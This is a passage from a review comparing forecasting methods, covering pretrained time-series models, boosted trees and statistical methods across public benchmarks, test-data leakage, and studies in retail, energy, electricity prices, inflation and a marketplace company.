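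GIFT-Eval adds up the losses of all series in a data set before dividing by the total of the outcomes, so the largest series count most. fev-bench scales each series separately. A retailer with a few bestsellers and thousands of slow items could therefore find one benchmark much more relevant than the other.

In September 2026 Meyer, Sole and colleagues compiled the standings of pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a newer benchmark of 98 tasks. TIME's 50 data sets cover 2020 to 2025, and its designers assembled them to avoid overlap with public training corpora. The table shows a selection of the standings.

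| Model | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval CRPS | fev-bench quantile skill | TIME CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 | 0.456 | 48.7 | 0.536 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 | 0.467 | – | – |
| t0-beta | 256 | 0.474 | 46.7 | 0.555 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2,450 | 0.476 | 44.4 | 0.539 |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 | 0.478 | 45.5 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 119 | 0.485 | 47.3 | 0.556 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.516 | 39.3 | 0.589 |

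TimesFM-3 came first on all three benchmarks, but by small margins. Its error was 2.5% below that of the next model on GIFT-Eval, about 3% below on fev-bench and 0.6% below on TIME. When Google Research announced the model in August 2026, it described TimesFM-3 as significantly better than other models across major benchmarks.

The ranking below first place changes with the benchmark. Chronos-2 came second on fev-bench, where it can use covariates, but only ninth on GIFT-Eval. Model size explains little of the ranking, since TiRex-2 almost matched the largest Toto on GIFT-Eval with a thirtieth of the parameters. The differences between these models are much smaller than their lead over the seasonal naive forecast, so a user choosing among the leaders might reasonably decide based on covariate support, speed or licence terms.

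### Differences between types of series

An average over a hundred tasks may not describe any particular business. Shchur and colleagues recalculated their scores with equal weight for each frequency group, which gave monthly, quarterly and yearly series more influence. The ranking of the top models hardly changed, but the statistical ensemble's skill rose from 20.7% to 23.2%, while CatBoost's fell from 23.0% to 20.5% and TFT's from 32.2% to 26.9%. This is expected in theory because low-frequency series are short and leave little data for training a flexible model. Chronos-2 lost only about three points, to 44.1%, because it was already trained on other series.

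GIFT-Eval has only one quarterly and one yearly task, so it offers almost no evidence on low-frequency series. Its breakdowns by forecast horizon are more useful. Among 17 pretrained models, t0-alpha ranked 12th on short horizons, ninth on medium ones and sixth on long ones.

Meyer, Sole and colleagues also tested how much history t0-alpha needs, using 12 of the GIFT-Eval tasks. When the model was given only the last 64 observations, its error rose by 42% on hourly series but by 3.7% on series recorded daily or less often. Sixty-four hours is too short to show a weekly pattern, whereas 64 days cover nine weeks.

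In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared models on particular patterns by altering real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. They strengthened one feature at a time, such as the slope of an existing trend, the amount of change in the seasonal pattern or the effect of a covariate. Of seven pretrained models, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error on at least five of the eight features in every group of tasks. Another model was better for some features, and choosing the best model for a feature gave more accurate forecasts on real series with that feature than choosing the overall leader. The study compared the pretrained models only with four simple methods, such as repeating the last value or extending a straight line, so it can't show on which features trees or ARIMA would do better.

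Benchmark rank is a poor guide to how well a model forecasts rare events, because both benchmarks score only quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. A hospital or a retailer setting safety stocks may need the 0.99 quantile. When asked for it, the released software for t0-alpha and TiRex returns the 0.9 quantile. In tests on GIFT-Eval, about 11% of outcomes exceeded t0-alpha's supposed 0.99 quantile, when 1% should have. Chronos-2 learned the 0.99 quantile in training, and 1.6% of outcomes on the 12 tasks exceeded it. However, its 80% intervals contained only 74% of outcomes, compared with 80% for t0-alpha.

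### Leakage

The most serious objection to these results is that pretrained models may have learned from the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data behind 22 models and counted 401 test data sets, of which only about 6% had never been in a training corpus. Lag-Llama and Timer trained on an Australian electricity demand data set that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as an unseen test.

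Such overlaps are hard to find because data sets circulate under several names and in altered forms. One collection of electricity readings appears as "Electricity" in two archives and as "ECL" in a third, and another data set is the Australian demand series with its values divided by 1,000.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues call this direct leakage. Indirect leakage occurs when a model trains on other series that moved with the test series at the same time. They describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having trained on metro data. When its bus, road and train data stopped before the test period, its mean absolute error was 439. When those series ran through the test period, the error fell to 248, because the model had learned from them what happened to the metro.

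Almost every training series in that experiment was closely related to the test series, so Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues also tried a case where few were. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the 2020 crash. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020, overlapping the test period. Up to May, the average error was 217 without the overlap and 190 with it, or 12% lower. After that, the errors were equal. The overlap helped in eight of ten runs, even though the indices supplied under 1% of the training observations.

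Researchers can measure the effect of direct leakage by retraining a model without the overlapping data. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) reports that Aksu and co-authors did this with an early version of Moirai. The original, which had trained on earlier parts of the GIFT-Eval series, did better than the retrained version on most of the affected data sets, and its advantage grew with the forecast horizon. Podest and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the overlapping data and training a separate TiRex-2 for each benchmark. Chronos-2 had also trained on earlier parts of GIFT-Eval series, so on that benchmark they compared TiRex-2 with a version of Chronos-2 trained without the overlap. TiRex-2 was more accurate than this version, and also more accurate than the ordinary Chronos-2 when both had the same training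 data.

fev-bench handles overlap through a scoring rule. Developers must report every task whose data set, at the same frequency, was in their training data. Shchur and colleagues then discard the model's result on that task and substitute the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that had trained on none of the benchmark's data. Simply dropping the task would leave each model with a different set of tasks, and the scores would no longer be comparable. For t0-alpha, which had eight such tasks, the rule lowered the skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%.

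As a check, Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai 2.0, which had too many overlaps, and removed all ten tasks on which any other model had one. Chronos-2's skill fell from 47.3% to 47.0%, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The rule's weakness is that it relies on developers knowing and reporting what they trained on. It also doesn't count a daily version of an hourly series as an overlap, although Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that it should, because both versions record the same ups and downs. The rule doesn't address indirect leakage either.

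### How large the advantage from leakage is

In November 2026, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati published the most direct estimate for a released model. The training files for Chronos contain daily rainfall from one group of US gauges but not from others in the same network. Yang and colleagues took 299 periods that matched the training files value by value, and 300 from neighbouring gauges over the same years, 2010 to 2014. For each period, four versions of the original Chronos used the previous 512 days to forecast the next 64. The researchers scored the forecasts by the loss that Chronos minimizes in training, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what happened.

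Chronos had slightly higher loss at the gauges it had seen in training, whereas leakage should have lowered it. Rainfall at those gauges was apparently harder to forecast, as five versions of other models that had not trained on any of the gauges also did worse there. After adjusting for this difficulty, Yang and colleagues calculated that an advantage from leakage of more than about 5% was incompatible with the data, though this bound depends on the adjustment being right. The study could reliably have detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The bound is tighter than that because the estimated effect was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce.

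A second experiment suggests why the advantage is small. Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall records in a training set and counted how many exposures to a record a model needed before it forecast that record unusually well. Two versions of Chronos needed about 10 and 20 exposures, TimesFM needed about 10, and a small Moirai model showed no effect even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of a gauge's record about once, and a whole 576-day period almost never.

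The result doesn't rule out leakage for every model. TimesFM was the only family that clearly learned from near-copies and blends of the test records as well as exact copies, and the published training schedule for its first version implies several passes over the data. Yang and colleagues tested its first two generations, not TimesFM-3. The study also covers only rainfall, and its bound doesn't cover indirect leakage, because the neighbouring gauges recorded many of the same storms.

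An advantage of 5% would be enough to reorder the leading models, whose scores on GIFT-Eval are often 1% or 2% apart. But it would explain only a small part of the 34% difference in error between Chronos-2 and the statistical ensemble on fev-bench, even allowing for the different measures of error. Indirect leakage could be larger where one shock affects many series. For example, six fev-bench tasks concern Covid in the UK, and a model might have learned the shape of those waves from other countries' data.

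### Live tests

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues propose starting the test data after the latest training date of any model in the comparison, to rule out both kinds of leakage. Developers could then train on whatever they like. TS-Arena, a live platform from the same research group, applies this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. Its *Models* page lists 27 versions of 12 pretrained model families, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

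The other entries in TS-Arena are four fixed rules: naive, seasonal naive, a moving average and a seasonal average. It has no ARIMA, ETS or boosted trees, so it can show which pretrained model is best on new data and whether that model beats a simple rule, but not whether a company should replace its existing LightGBM model.

Shchur and colleagues see live tests as a complement to benchmarks, because developers may have to wait months for the outcomes. Kaggle-style contests with hidden outcomes avoid the wait, but they usually limit the number of attempts and don't show researchers which series their model failed on. Private business data and artificial series, such as those Ebrahim and colleagues generated to test TimesFM-3, also avoid direct leakage.

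### The criticism of weak statistical baselines

Rob Hyndman, who developed much of the standard software for ARIMA and ETS, is not yet convinced that pretrained models are more accurate in general. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that they change how organizations produce forecasts, since one model can serve every series without being fitted to each one. On accuracy, he relies on Christoph Bergmeir's 2024 paper, *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*. According to Hyndman, Bergmeir found that papers on pretrained models often left out statistical methods, chose them selectively or implemented them badly. These papers often tested a single classical model, although the strong benchmark in the competitions was an average of several.

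fev-bench answers part of this criticism. It includes the ensemble that did well in M4, as well as automatic ARIMA and ETS, and the pretrained models beat all of them by a wide margin. Chronos-2 and its competitors are also more accurate than the models Bergmeir could examine in 2024.

However, Shchur and colleagues handicapped the statistical methods in some ways. To save time, they gave these methods only the last 1,000 observations and capped the season at 200 steps. A day contains 288 five-minute intervals, so the methods could not model a daily cycle on the 13 tasks with data every minute or every five minutes. The ensemble also exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks and was given the seasonal naive method's score for those tasks.

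The four failures had little effect. If the ensemble had done as well on those tasks as on the other 96, its quantile skill would be about 21.5% instead of 20.7%. The cap on season length probably lowered the score more, although nobody has published a run without it. Even with frequencies weighted equally, which reduces the influence of the fastest series, Chronos-2's error was 27% below the ensemble's. Better settings would narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it on a mixture of tasks like this one.

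Hyndman's criticism applies more strongly to the other tests. The rankings that Meyer, Sole and colleagues compiled leave out statistical methods on the grounds that pretrained models systematically beat them. TS-Arena and the studies of individual features include only simple rules.

Hyndman is also concerned about cost. He describes ETS, ARIMA and simple combinations of them as cheap, fast and easy to explain, while a pretrained model may bring hosting costs and dependence on a supplier. The fev-bench running times support his description of ETS, which took 3.5 seconds per 100 series without a graphics processor, but not of the ensemble, which took 147 seconds. A pretrained model is also hard to explain to a manager who asks why the forecast for March is low, and running times don't measure that difficulty.

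His main advice is to ignore leaderboards and test the candidates on the organization's own data, with a rolling origin and a properly built statistical baseline. Pretrained models have made such tests quicker. At 0.8 seconds per 100 series, Chronos-2 could forecast a chain's 20,000 sales series from one origin in under three minutes, so most of the work would go into the tree-based and statistical models it is compared with.

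## Comparisons within retail, energy, economics and other fields

A study of one field is more specific than a public benchmark but less specific than a test on an organization's own data. One team runs all the models on the same kind of series, often with the inputs that forecasters in that field use, such as planned promotions in retail or weather forecasts in energy. Different model families are most accurate in different fields, and many of these differences are due to the inputs, the length of the records and the work spent on each model.

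### Retail and restaurants

*Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily sales of hygiene products in 446 shops of a retailer in south-eastern Europe. The 46,841 series were about two years long on average, with zero sales on roughly two days in three. The covariates included prices, promotions, holidays and the prices of competitors within a kilometre. The forecasts covered 26 weeks, and the table gives root mean squared errors for the weekly totals.

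| Model | One model per product group | One model for all products |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | 7.77 | 14.06 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 |

A baseline that forecast the mean scored 12.02. ETS scored 26.03, probably because it extended chance trends in sparse series over half a year.

The trees led partly because of how they were tested. They forecast one day ahead and received each day's actual sales before forecasting the next, whereas the networks forecast all 182 days from a single date. A retailer planning half a year ahead would not have those sales, so the trees' score probably understates their error over 26 weeks. Hobor and colleagues reran the networks with daily updates and found no improvement. A network given yesterday's sales should beat one forecasting months ahead, so this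 suggests that the networks had not learned to use recent sales.

Other details also suggest that the networks were weak. With one model per product group, N-BEATS forecasts were about 74% too high on average, and both N-BEATS and N-HiTS did worse than the mean. The researchers tuned the models on a random 10% of the data. In one setting, a single pass through the data took TFT about three days, while XGBoost finished training in 15 minutes. N-BEATS and N-HiTS have identical published scores on all eight measures for all products together, which is probably a mistake. The study is good evidence that boosted trees reach a reasonable result quickly on sparse sales with many covariates, but weak evidence about how well a carefully trained network could do.

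The study also shows that data preparation can make tree-based forecasts less accurate. A neural network filled gaps in the training data, and in one product group the filled-in sales had a standard deviation of 0.53, against 5.42 for the real ones. When LightGBM was trained on the data with the gaps filled, its error in the per-group setting rose from 4.85 to 10.76.

*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) compares more recent networks with LightGBM on four public data sets, with forecasts up to a year ahead. TFT, TimesFM and Chronos were less accurate than LightGBM on every data set. The network that came closest was a world model, which simulates how a system develops. After the researchers retuned both models, the world model was clearly less accurate than LightGBM in 17 of 48 paired comparisons and clearly more accurate in three. The average of the two models' forecasts was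 clearly more accurate than LightGBM in 16 comparisons and clearly less accurate in two. Averaging therefore helped even though the network was usually the weaker model, as expected when two models' errors differ.

These results seem to contradict fev-bench, where Chronos-2 was far ahead of the boosted trees. Covariates may explain much of the difference. According to Obermeier and colleagues, the tree models in fev-bench ran without covariates, so they could not use the prices and promotions that make them strong in retail. The horizon may matter too, since forecasting a year of daily sales means predicting much further ahead than most benchmark tasks require.

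*Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (Arab and Benitez, 2025) compared forecasts of hourly sales 14 days ahead for four German restaurants, each from a different chain. The goal was to forecast sales for a network of thousands. The data covered two years of sales, plus weather, holidays and the time of day. Boosted trees did best in all four restaurants, though Chronos-Bolt, which used only past sales, matched them in three. Prophet, a parametric model that adds up a trend, seasons and holidays, did worse than both. The study did not test ARIMA or ETS, and four restaurants are too few to establish a ranking for thousands. The result suggests that when sales have a strong daily and weekly rhythm, past sales alone may contain most of the information a model can use.

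### Energy

The FETS benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison in energy. Its 54 series cover national and industrial demand, wind and solar output, household use, heating, vehicle charging, prices and the grid. Most are recorded every 15 minutes, and the models forecast one to three days ahead from 35 successive dates. Obermeier and colleagues trained XGBoost and a random forest on the full history of each series and chose their inputs and settings automatically, with 250 tuning trials for each quantile. The pretrained models received at most the last 8,000 observations, and only a separate version of Chronos-2 was fine-tuned.

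The table shows the median of the root mean squared error divided by the average absolute value of the series, so 0.05 means an error of about 5% of the typical level.

| Model | Demand | Wind and solar | Market prices | Households | All 54 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.038 | 0.347 | 0.308 | 0.791 | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 with covariates | 0.058 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 0.795 | 0.474 |
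| Chronos-2 without covariates | 0.041 | 0.562 | 0.331 | 0.785 | 0.573 |
| XGBoost | 0.063 | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.985 | 0.611 |
| Random forest | 0.108 | 0.603 | 0.456 | 1.00 | 0.696 |

Chronos-2 with covariates had an error 23% lower than XGBoost's, and it beat all the trained tree models by a statistically significant margin. For wind and solar power, having weather forecasts mattered more than the choice of model family. The forecasts cut Chronos-2's error by 38%, and without them it did worse than XGBoost did with them. For single households, covariates did not help Chronos-2.

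The kind of series affected the error far more than the choice of model. Chronos-2's typical error was about 4% on demand, where the habits of thousands of customers average out, and 79% on individual households. On the activation of reserve power, which grid operators use to correct sudden imbalances, every model's typical error was more than twice the average level of the series.

The trees do worse partly because of the way they forecast. The XGBoost model in the table forecasts recursively, for up to 288 steps. A second version, which forecast all the steps at once, had an error of 0.783 on households, level with the pretrained models. However, it did worse than the recursive version on wind and solar power.

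The design also made forecasting harder for the trees than it would be in practice. The researchers tuned them on at most the last 5,000 observations before the test, which is 52 days of quarter-hourly data, and did not retrain them during the test, whereas an operator could retrain every week. The test covers about 47 days of each quarter-hourly series, although the season made no notable difference in a check on a few longer series. Leakage is unlikely to explain the result. None of the series appears in the published training data of the pretrained models, and Chronos-2 was still ahead of XGBoost, at 0.38 against 0.46, on the data sets least exposed to leakage.

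Chronos-2 fine-tuned on each series was the most accurate model in 18% of the settings, more than any other, but its median error was 0.599, compared with 0.472 for Chronos-2 with covariates and no fine-tuning. Amazon's documentation recommends fine-tuning only on collections of about a hundred series or more.

FETS left out classical models and networks trained on each task. Research on electricity prices has compared them for years.

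### Electricity prices from 2018 to 2026

In a day-ahead market, traders submit bids for all 24 hours of the next day at once, using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Lago, De Ridder and De Schutter (2018), in *Forecasting spot electricity prices*, compared 27 models on Belgian prices from 2010 to November 2016. They kept the last year for testing, refitted every model daily and measured error with sMAPE.

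| Model | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network with two hidden layers | 12.34 |
| Recurrent networks (two types) | 13.04 and 13.06 |
| XGBoost | 13.74 |
| Best linear regression with automatic choice of inputs | 13.76 |
| Convolutional network | 13.91 |
| Random forest | 15.39 |
| TBATS (exponential smoothing with several seasons) | 17.9 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 23.40 |

The best network was significantly more accurate than every other model. Obermeier and colleagues give 13.7 to 13.9% as the range for boosted trees, but that is the range for a group that also includes the convolutional network and two linear regressions.

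TBATS and seasonal ARIMA used only past Belgian prices. The linear regression could choose among hundreds of inputs, including French prices and forecasts of demand and generation, and its error was 4.1 points lower than that of TBATS. Replacing the regression with the best network lowered the error by another 1.4 points. The additional inputs therefore reduced error about three times as much as the nonlinear model did. Boosted trees were barely more accurate than the linear regression when given the same kind of information.

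Lago and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test, for the success of the plain feed-forward network. It has fewer parameters than the recurrent and convolutional networks, so about five years of hourly training data may have been enough for it but not for them. The other networks also process past data and next-day information separately before combining them, which makes it harder to learn interactions such as that between yesterday's price and tomorrow's demand. The feed-forward network also forecast Belgian and French prices together, which improved the deep networks but not the other models.

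*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) extended the comparison to five markets with two-year test periods. Averaging several neural networks gave mean absolute errors 2 to 8% lower than averaging several regularized linear regressions, which shrink the weights on unhelpful inputs to zero. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022) describes this as clear evidence for the more complex method. But the linear average had a 9% lower root mean squared error in France and a slightly lower one in Belgium. That measure penalizes large errors more, so a trader worried about price spikes might have preferred the linear average.

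The newest comparison, *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026), adds pretrained models. It uses German, Polish and Spanish prices from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the European energy crisis. The two benchmarks are a regularized linear regression, averaged over training windows from eight weeks to three years, and a neural network with two hidden layers that outputs a full distribution for each hour. The table gives mean absolute errors.

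| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Purpose-built network | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| Linear regression | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 16.82 | 13.88 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |

TabPFN-3 is a neural network pretrained only on artificial tables, so it cannot have seen the test prices. It received a table with one row for each of the last 1,449 days, containing recent prices, demand and renewable forecasts, and the weekday, much like one prepared for boosted trees. Moirai 2.0 cannot use covariates, and TimesFM-2.5 uses them only in a linear correction to its forecast. The ranking suggests that forecasting next-day prices is mainly a tabular problem, where the relation between tomorrow's conditions and tomorrow's price matters more than the shape of the price curve.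 Boosted trees are a natural choice for such a problem, but Lipiecki and Weron did not test them.

Lower forecast errors brought only slightly higher profits. Lipiecki and Weron simulated a trader with a 1 MWh battery who buys in a cheap hour and sells in an expensive one. With bids at any price, the trader earned €132,716 in Germany over five years using a version of TabPFN-3 adapted to time series. This was 1.7% more than with the purpose-built network, although TabPFN-3's error was 12% lower. Chronos-2 had a larger error than either, but the trader still earned €129,689 with it. Perfect foresight would have brought €143,474. A battery owner mainly needs to know which hours will be cheapest and most expensive, and all these models usually identified them. With the most cautious bids, which depend on the predicted quantiles, the trader earned more with the purpose-built network than with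 TabPFN-3 in all three markets.

### Inflation and other economic series

Economic forecasters have much shorter records. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) summarizes the main results on US inflation. Medeiros and co-authors (2021) found that random forests beat the standard benchmarks. Almosova and Andresen (2023) found that recurrent networks were slightly better than an autoregression and about as accurate as a seasonal ARIMA model. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) describes the networks' gain over the autoregression as not significant, and contrasts this result with work on the US and Brazil in which learned models did better on the price series of individual items. Hundreds of item series give a flexible model many more observations than a single national index.

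Later work has found smaller or less consistent gains from trees. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) compares nine methods of forecasting inflation in the United States and the euro area, including ARIMA, several vector autoregressions and a random forest that outputs distributions. The naive forecast did "surprisingly well". The forest improved at longer horizons, probably because its inputs included older inflation values.

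Simple arithmetic explains why the naive forecast is so hard to beat one month ahead. Suppose monthly inflation follows an AR(1) model with $\phi = 0.95$, so it drifts back to its average slowly. A forecaster who knows the model exactly has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ one month ahead, and the naive forecast has

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}\right) = 1.026\,\sigma^2$$

Knowing the model perfectly reduces the root mean squared error by only about 1.3%. Twelve months ahead, the reduction is about 12%, because inflation has had time to return towards its average. A flexible model can do much better at short horizons only if it has information that past inflation doesn't contain.

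Such information exists, but using it adds estimation error. The US database that Ebrahim and colleagues used has 101 complete monthly series from January 1990 to June 2026, or 438 months. An ordinary regression on the latest values of all 101 series has an estimation error of about 30% of the noise variance, compared with 0.5% for an AR(1) model. Penalizing large weights or averaging many trees reduces this error but does not remove it. Chen and Wang recommend that forecasters with a short history and few variables start by comparing an autoregression, a Bayesian vector autoregression (which pulls its many coefficients towards simple values) and a pretrained model without further training.

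Pretrained models don't have to estimate their parameters from the target series, but the series can still be hard to predict. In the leakage-free test by Ebrahim and colleagues, which used only outcomes from November 2025 onward, automatic ARIMA ranked first with an average MASE of 0.722. TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks. The test covers just eight months, so it can't settle the ranking, but it shows no advantage for the pretrained model.

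Flexible models help most in unusual periods. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Gao, Hazell and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on the distribution of individual UK price changes. The trees beat a benchmark that used only past inflation, but only in the volatile period after 2020. The researchers then combined the two forecasts using an algorithm that relies on the trees only when they have been doing well. The combined forecast was about as accurate as the benchmark before 2020 and better at every horizon afterwards. After a large shock, it matters whether many firms raise prices a little or a few raise them a lot, which the national index alone can't show. Attolico describes a similar pattern for GDP. Simple linear models compete closely with learned ones in stable years, while trees and recurrent networks can keep their predictive power longer in turbulent years if forecasters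 limit their complexity.

Trees can also fail badly after a shock. *LGB+* (2026) compares several methods with an autoregression on US economic series before and after the pandemic. In the later period, ordinary LightGBM and random forests had what the paper calls "catastrophic failures" on unemployment and industrial production. One likely reason is that the pandemic pushed many series far outside their earlier range, where trees cannot extrapolate. The autoregression also broke down on these two series. Because all the scores are ratios to its error, a good score in this period may still mean a poor forecast.

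*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) ranks a random forest first for forecasting inflation one quarter ahead, with neural networks far behind. This fits the theory, since neural networks tend to need larger samples.

### Short tests, uneven tuning and selective publication

*An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data* (2025), which is typical of many studies in economics, reports that XGBoost cut the error in predicting Indonesian inflation by 53% relative to a univariate benchmark. The data run from January 2015 to December 2021, and the test covers the last 16 months.

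Chance can produce large differences in so short a test. Suppose two models are equally accurate and the errors of each are independent from month to month, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models' errors. Over $n$ months, the ratio of their root mean squared errors then varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and 16 months, this is 15%. The 53% gain in Indonesia is too large to come from such chance variation alone, but all 16 months fall within the pandemic, and the result may not carry over to normal years. For the 13 quarters that *LGB+* uses to test GDP forecasts after the pandemic, the figure is 17%. For the five years of daily tests by Lipiecki and Weron, it is about 1.4% if each day counts as one observation, so TabPFN-3's 14% lead over the purpose-built network in Germany is very unlikely to be due to chance.

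Selective publication makes the problem worse. If many teams each compared a new model with an equally good benchmark over 16 months and published only gains of at least 10%, about a quarter would publish, and their average reported gain would be nearly 20%, although the true gain is zero. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in forecasting research, but it should be strongest where tests are short and every team has its own data, as in national inflation studies.

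Uneven tuning is harder to correct for, because more tuning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, the retuned LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the original in five comparisons and clearly less accurate in 11, apparently because the settings that did best on the tuning data were a poor fit for the later test period. A study that tunes one family heavily and leaves another on its defaults can therefore favor either one.

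Researchers also tend to know their own model best, which can bias a comparison in its favor. Lago and colleagues proposed four networks in their Belgian study, and three of them took the top three places. They tuned all 27 models with the same automated procedure, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because they had designed the networks for this market. In Lipiecki and Weron's study, by contrast, the most accurate model was a general-purpose network that neither of them had built, and it beat both benchmarks, which Weron had helped develop.

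## Evidence from forecasting systems in use

Companies that forecast every week or month face problems that research comparisons leave out, such as model maintenance and users' distrust. Their data are usually private, so pretrained models can't have trained on them. The most detailed recent study comes from Field Nation, an American online marketplace where businesses hire independent technicians for on-site work. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares the company's own forecasting rule with the main alternatives. Islam and Mohammed both work for Field Nation, and outsiders can't check their figures because the data are confidential.

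### The marketplace study

Field Nation forecasts the value of the work its customers buy each month. Its records cover 5,779 customers over 67 months, from January 2021 to July 2026. The company's seasonal rule takes the value from the same month last year and scales it by recent growth, so it needs at least 13 months of history. This requirement left 1,887 customers to test.

Islam and Mohammed tested 24 methods, including this rule, with plain seasonal naive as a reference. Six were pretrained models, used without further training. Five were global models, which the researchers retrained at each of eight test dates. The rest were classical methods, excluding ARIMA, and methods for intermittent demand. The test dates were three months apart, and at each one every method forecast the next six months for each customer. The table gives part of the ranking, with RMSSE averaged over 11,516 combinations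 of customer and date.

| Rank | Method | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAR (global network) | 0.806 |
| 2 | N-HiTS (global network) | 0.809 |
| 3 | TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 0.831 |
| 4 | Moirai 2.0 (pretrained) | 0.833 |
| 5 | IMAPA (for intermittent demand) | 0.838 |
| 7 | Weighted average of recent months | 0.850 |
| 8 | Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.852 |
| 14 | Automatic ETS | 0.879 |
| 16–18 | CatBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM | 0.901–0.908 |
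| 23 | The company's seasonal rule | 1.090 |
| 24 | Seasonal naive | 1.100 |
| 25 | Prophet | 1.231 |

The differences between the top methods are smaller than they appear in the table. DeepAR and N-HiTS need more history than some customers have, so they could not forecast about a tenth of the combinations. On the combinations that every method could forecast, IMAPA had the best average rank (10.33), followed by TimesFM-2.5 (10.43) and DeepAR (10.44). IMAPA adds up the series over longer periods, forecasts at each level of aggregation and averages the forecasts. The study's more cautious test counts each customer only once, and it requires ranks to differ by 0.92 to be distinguishable. Seven methods are within that distance of the best, including the simple weighted average.

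Boosted trees did worse than automatic ETS. Islam and Mohammed don't explain why, but the conditions that helped trees in M5 were weaker here. The panel has fewer than 400,000 monthly values, compared with up to 58 million daily values in M5.

### Why the total and the customers give opposite rankings

The seasonal rule ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the company's total monthly value, and no method was significantly better. But for individual customers, 19 of its 24 rivals were significantly better. The two tests used slightly different methods and dates, but when Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and eight dates for both, the rule still ranked second on the total and 17th on customers. Giving large customers more weight hardly helped it.

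For example, suppose 2,000 customers of equal size share a seasonal pattern in spending with a standard deviation of 5%, and each also has independent random variation of 40%. One method forecasts the value from the same month last year, and another forecasts the average of the last 12 months.

| Typical error, as % of average spending | One customer | Total of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same month last year | 57 | 1.3 |
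| Average of the last 12 months | 42 | 5.1 |

For a single customer, repeating last year's value also repeats last year's noise, which adds more error than capturing the season removes. In the total, the noise shrinks by a factor of √2,000, or about 45, so the season becomes the main thing to forecast. Field Nation's data have a similar structure. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, and the median customer's spending by 32%.

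Islam and Mohammed also tested the levels in between by grouping customers by size and forecasting each group's total. They scored the forecasts by weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), the total absolute error divided by the total of the outcomes. The rule fell from second place to 14th with five groups, each with more than a thousand customers, and to 16th with 625 groups. When customers were assigned to groups at random, it fell more slowly, to sixth with five groups and 16th with 625, because every group included some of the large customers.

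No model beat the rule on the total, but that test used only 126 forecast errors, compared with 66,068 in the test on customers. It could have failed to detect a model that was moderately better on the total.

Amazon divides its forecasting in the same way. Januschowski (2017), in a talk given while he worked there, distinguished strategic forecasts, such as overall demand for retail products, from operational forecasts for individual products. The strategic series are few, long and relatively smooth, and many econometricians work on them by hand.

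### Demand patterns and intervals

Forecasters often sort customers or products by how regularly orders arrive and how much order sizes vary. Islam and Mohammed redid this sorting at each test date, using only earlier data. The table also shows how often the company's 95% intervals contained the outcome, and how closely the methods' ranking on point forecasts matched their ranking on interval quality (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

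| Pattern | Best three methods | Coverage of 95% intervals | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (regular orders of similar size) | N-HiTS, DeepAR, Moirai 2.0 | 92.5% | 0.61 |
| Erratic (regular, size varies) | DeepAR, N-HiTS, TimesFM-2.5 | 88.4% | 0.55 |
| Intermittent (gaps, similar size) | IMAPA, Theta, TSB | 74.1% | 0.02 |
| Lumpy (gaps, size varies) | DeepAR, TimesFM-2.5, IMAPA | 74.2% | 0.31 |

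TSB is a variant of Croston's method. The intermittent group has only 579 of the 11,516 combinations, so the ranking of its top methods is uncertain.

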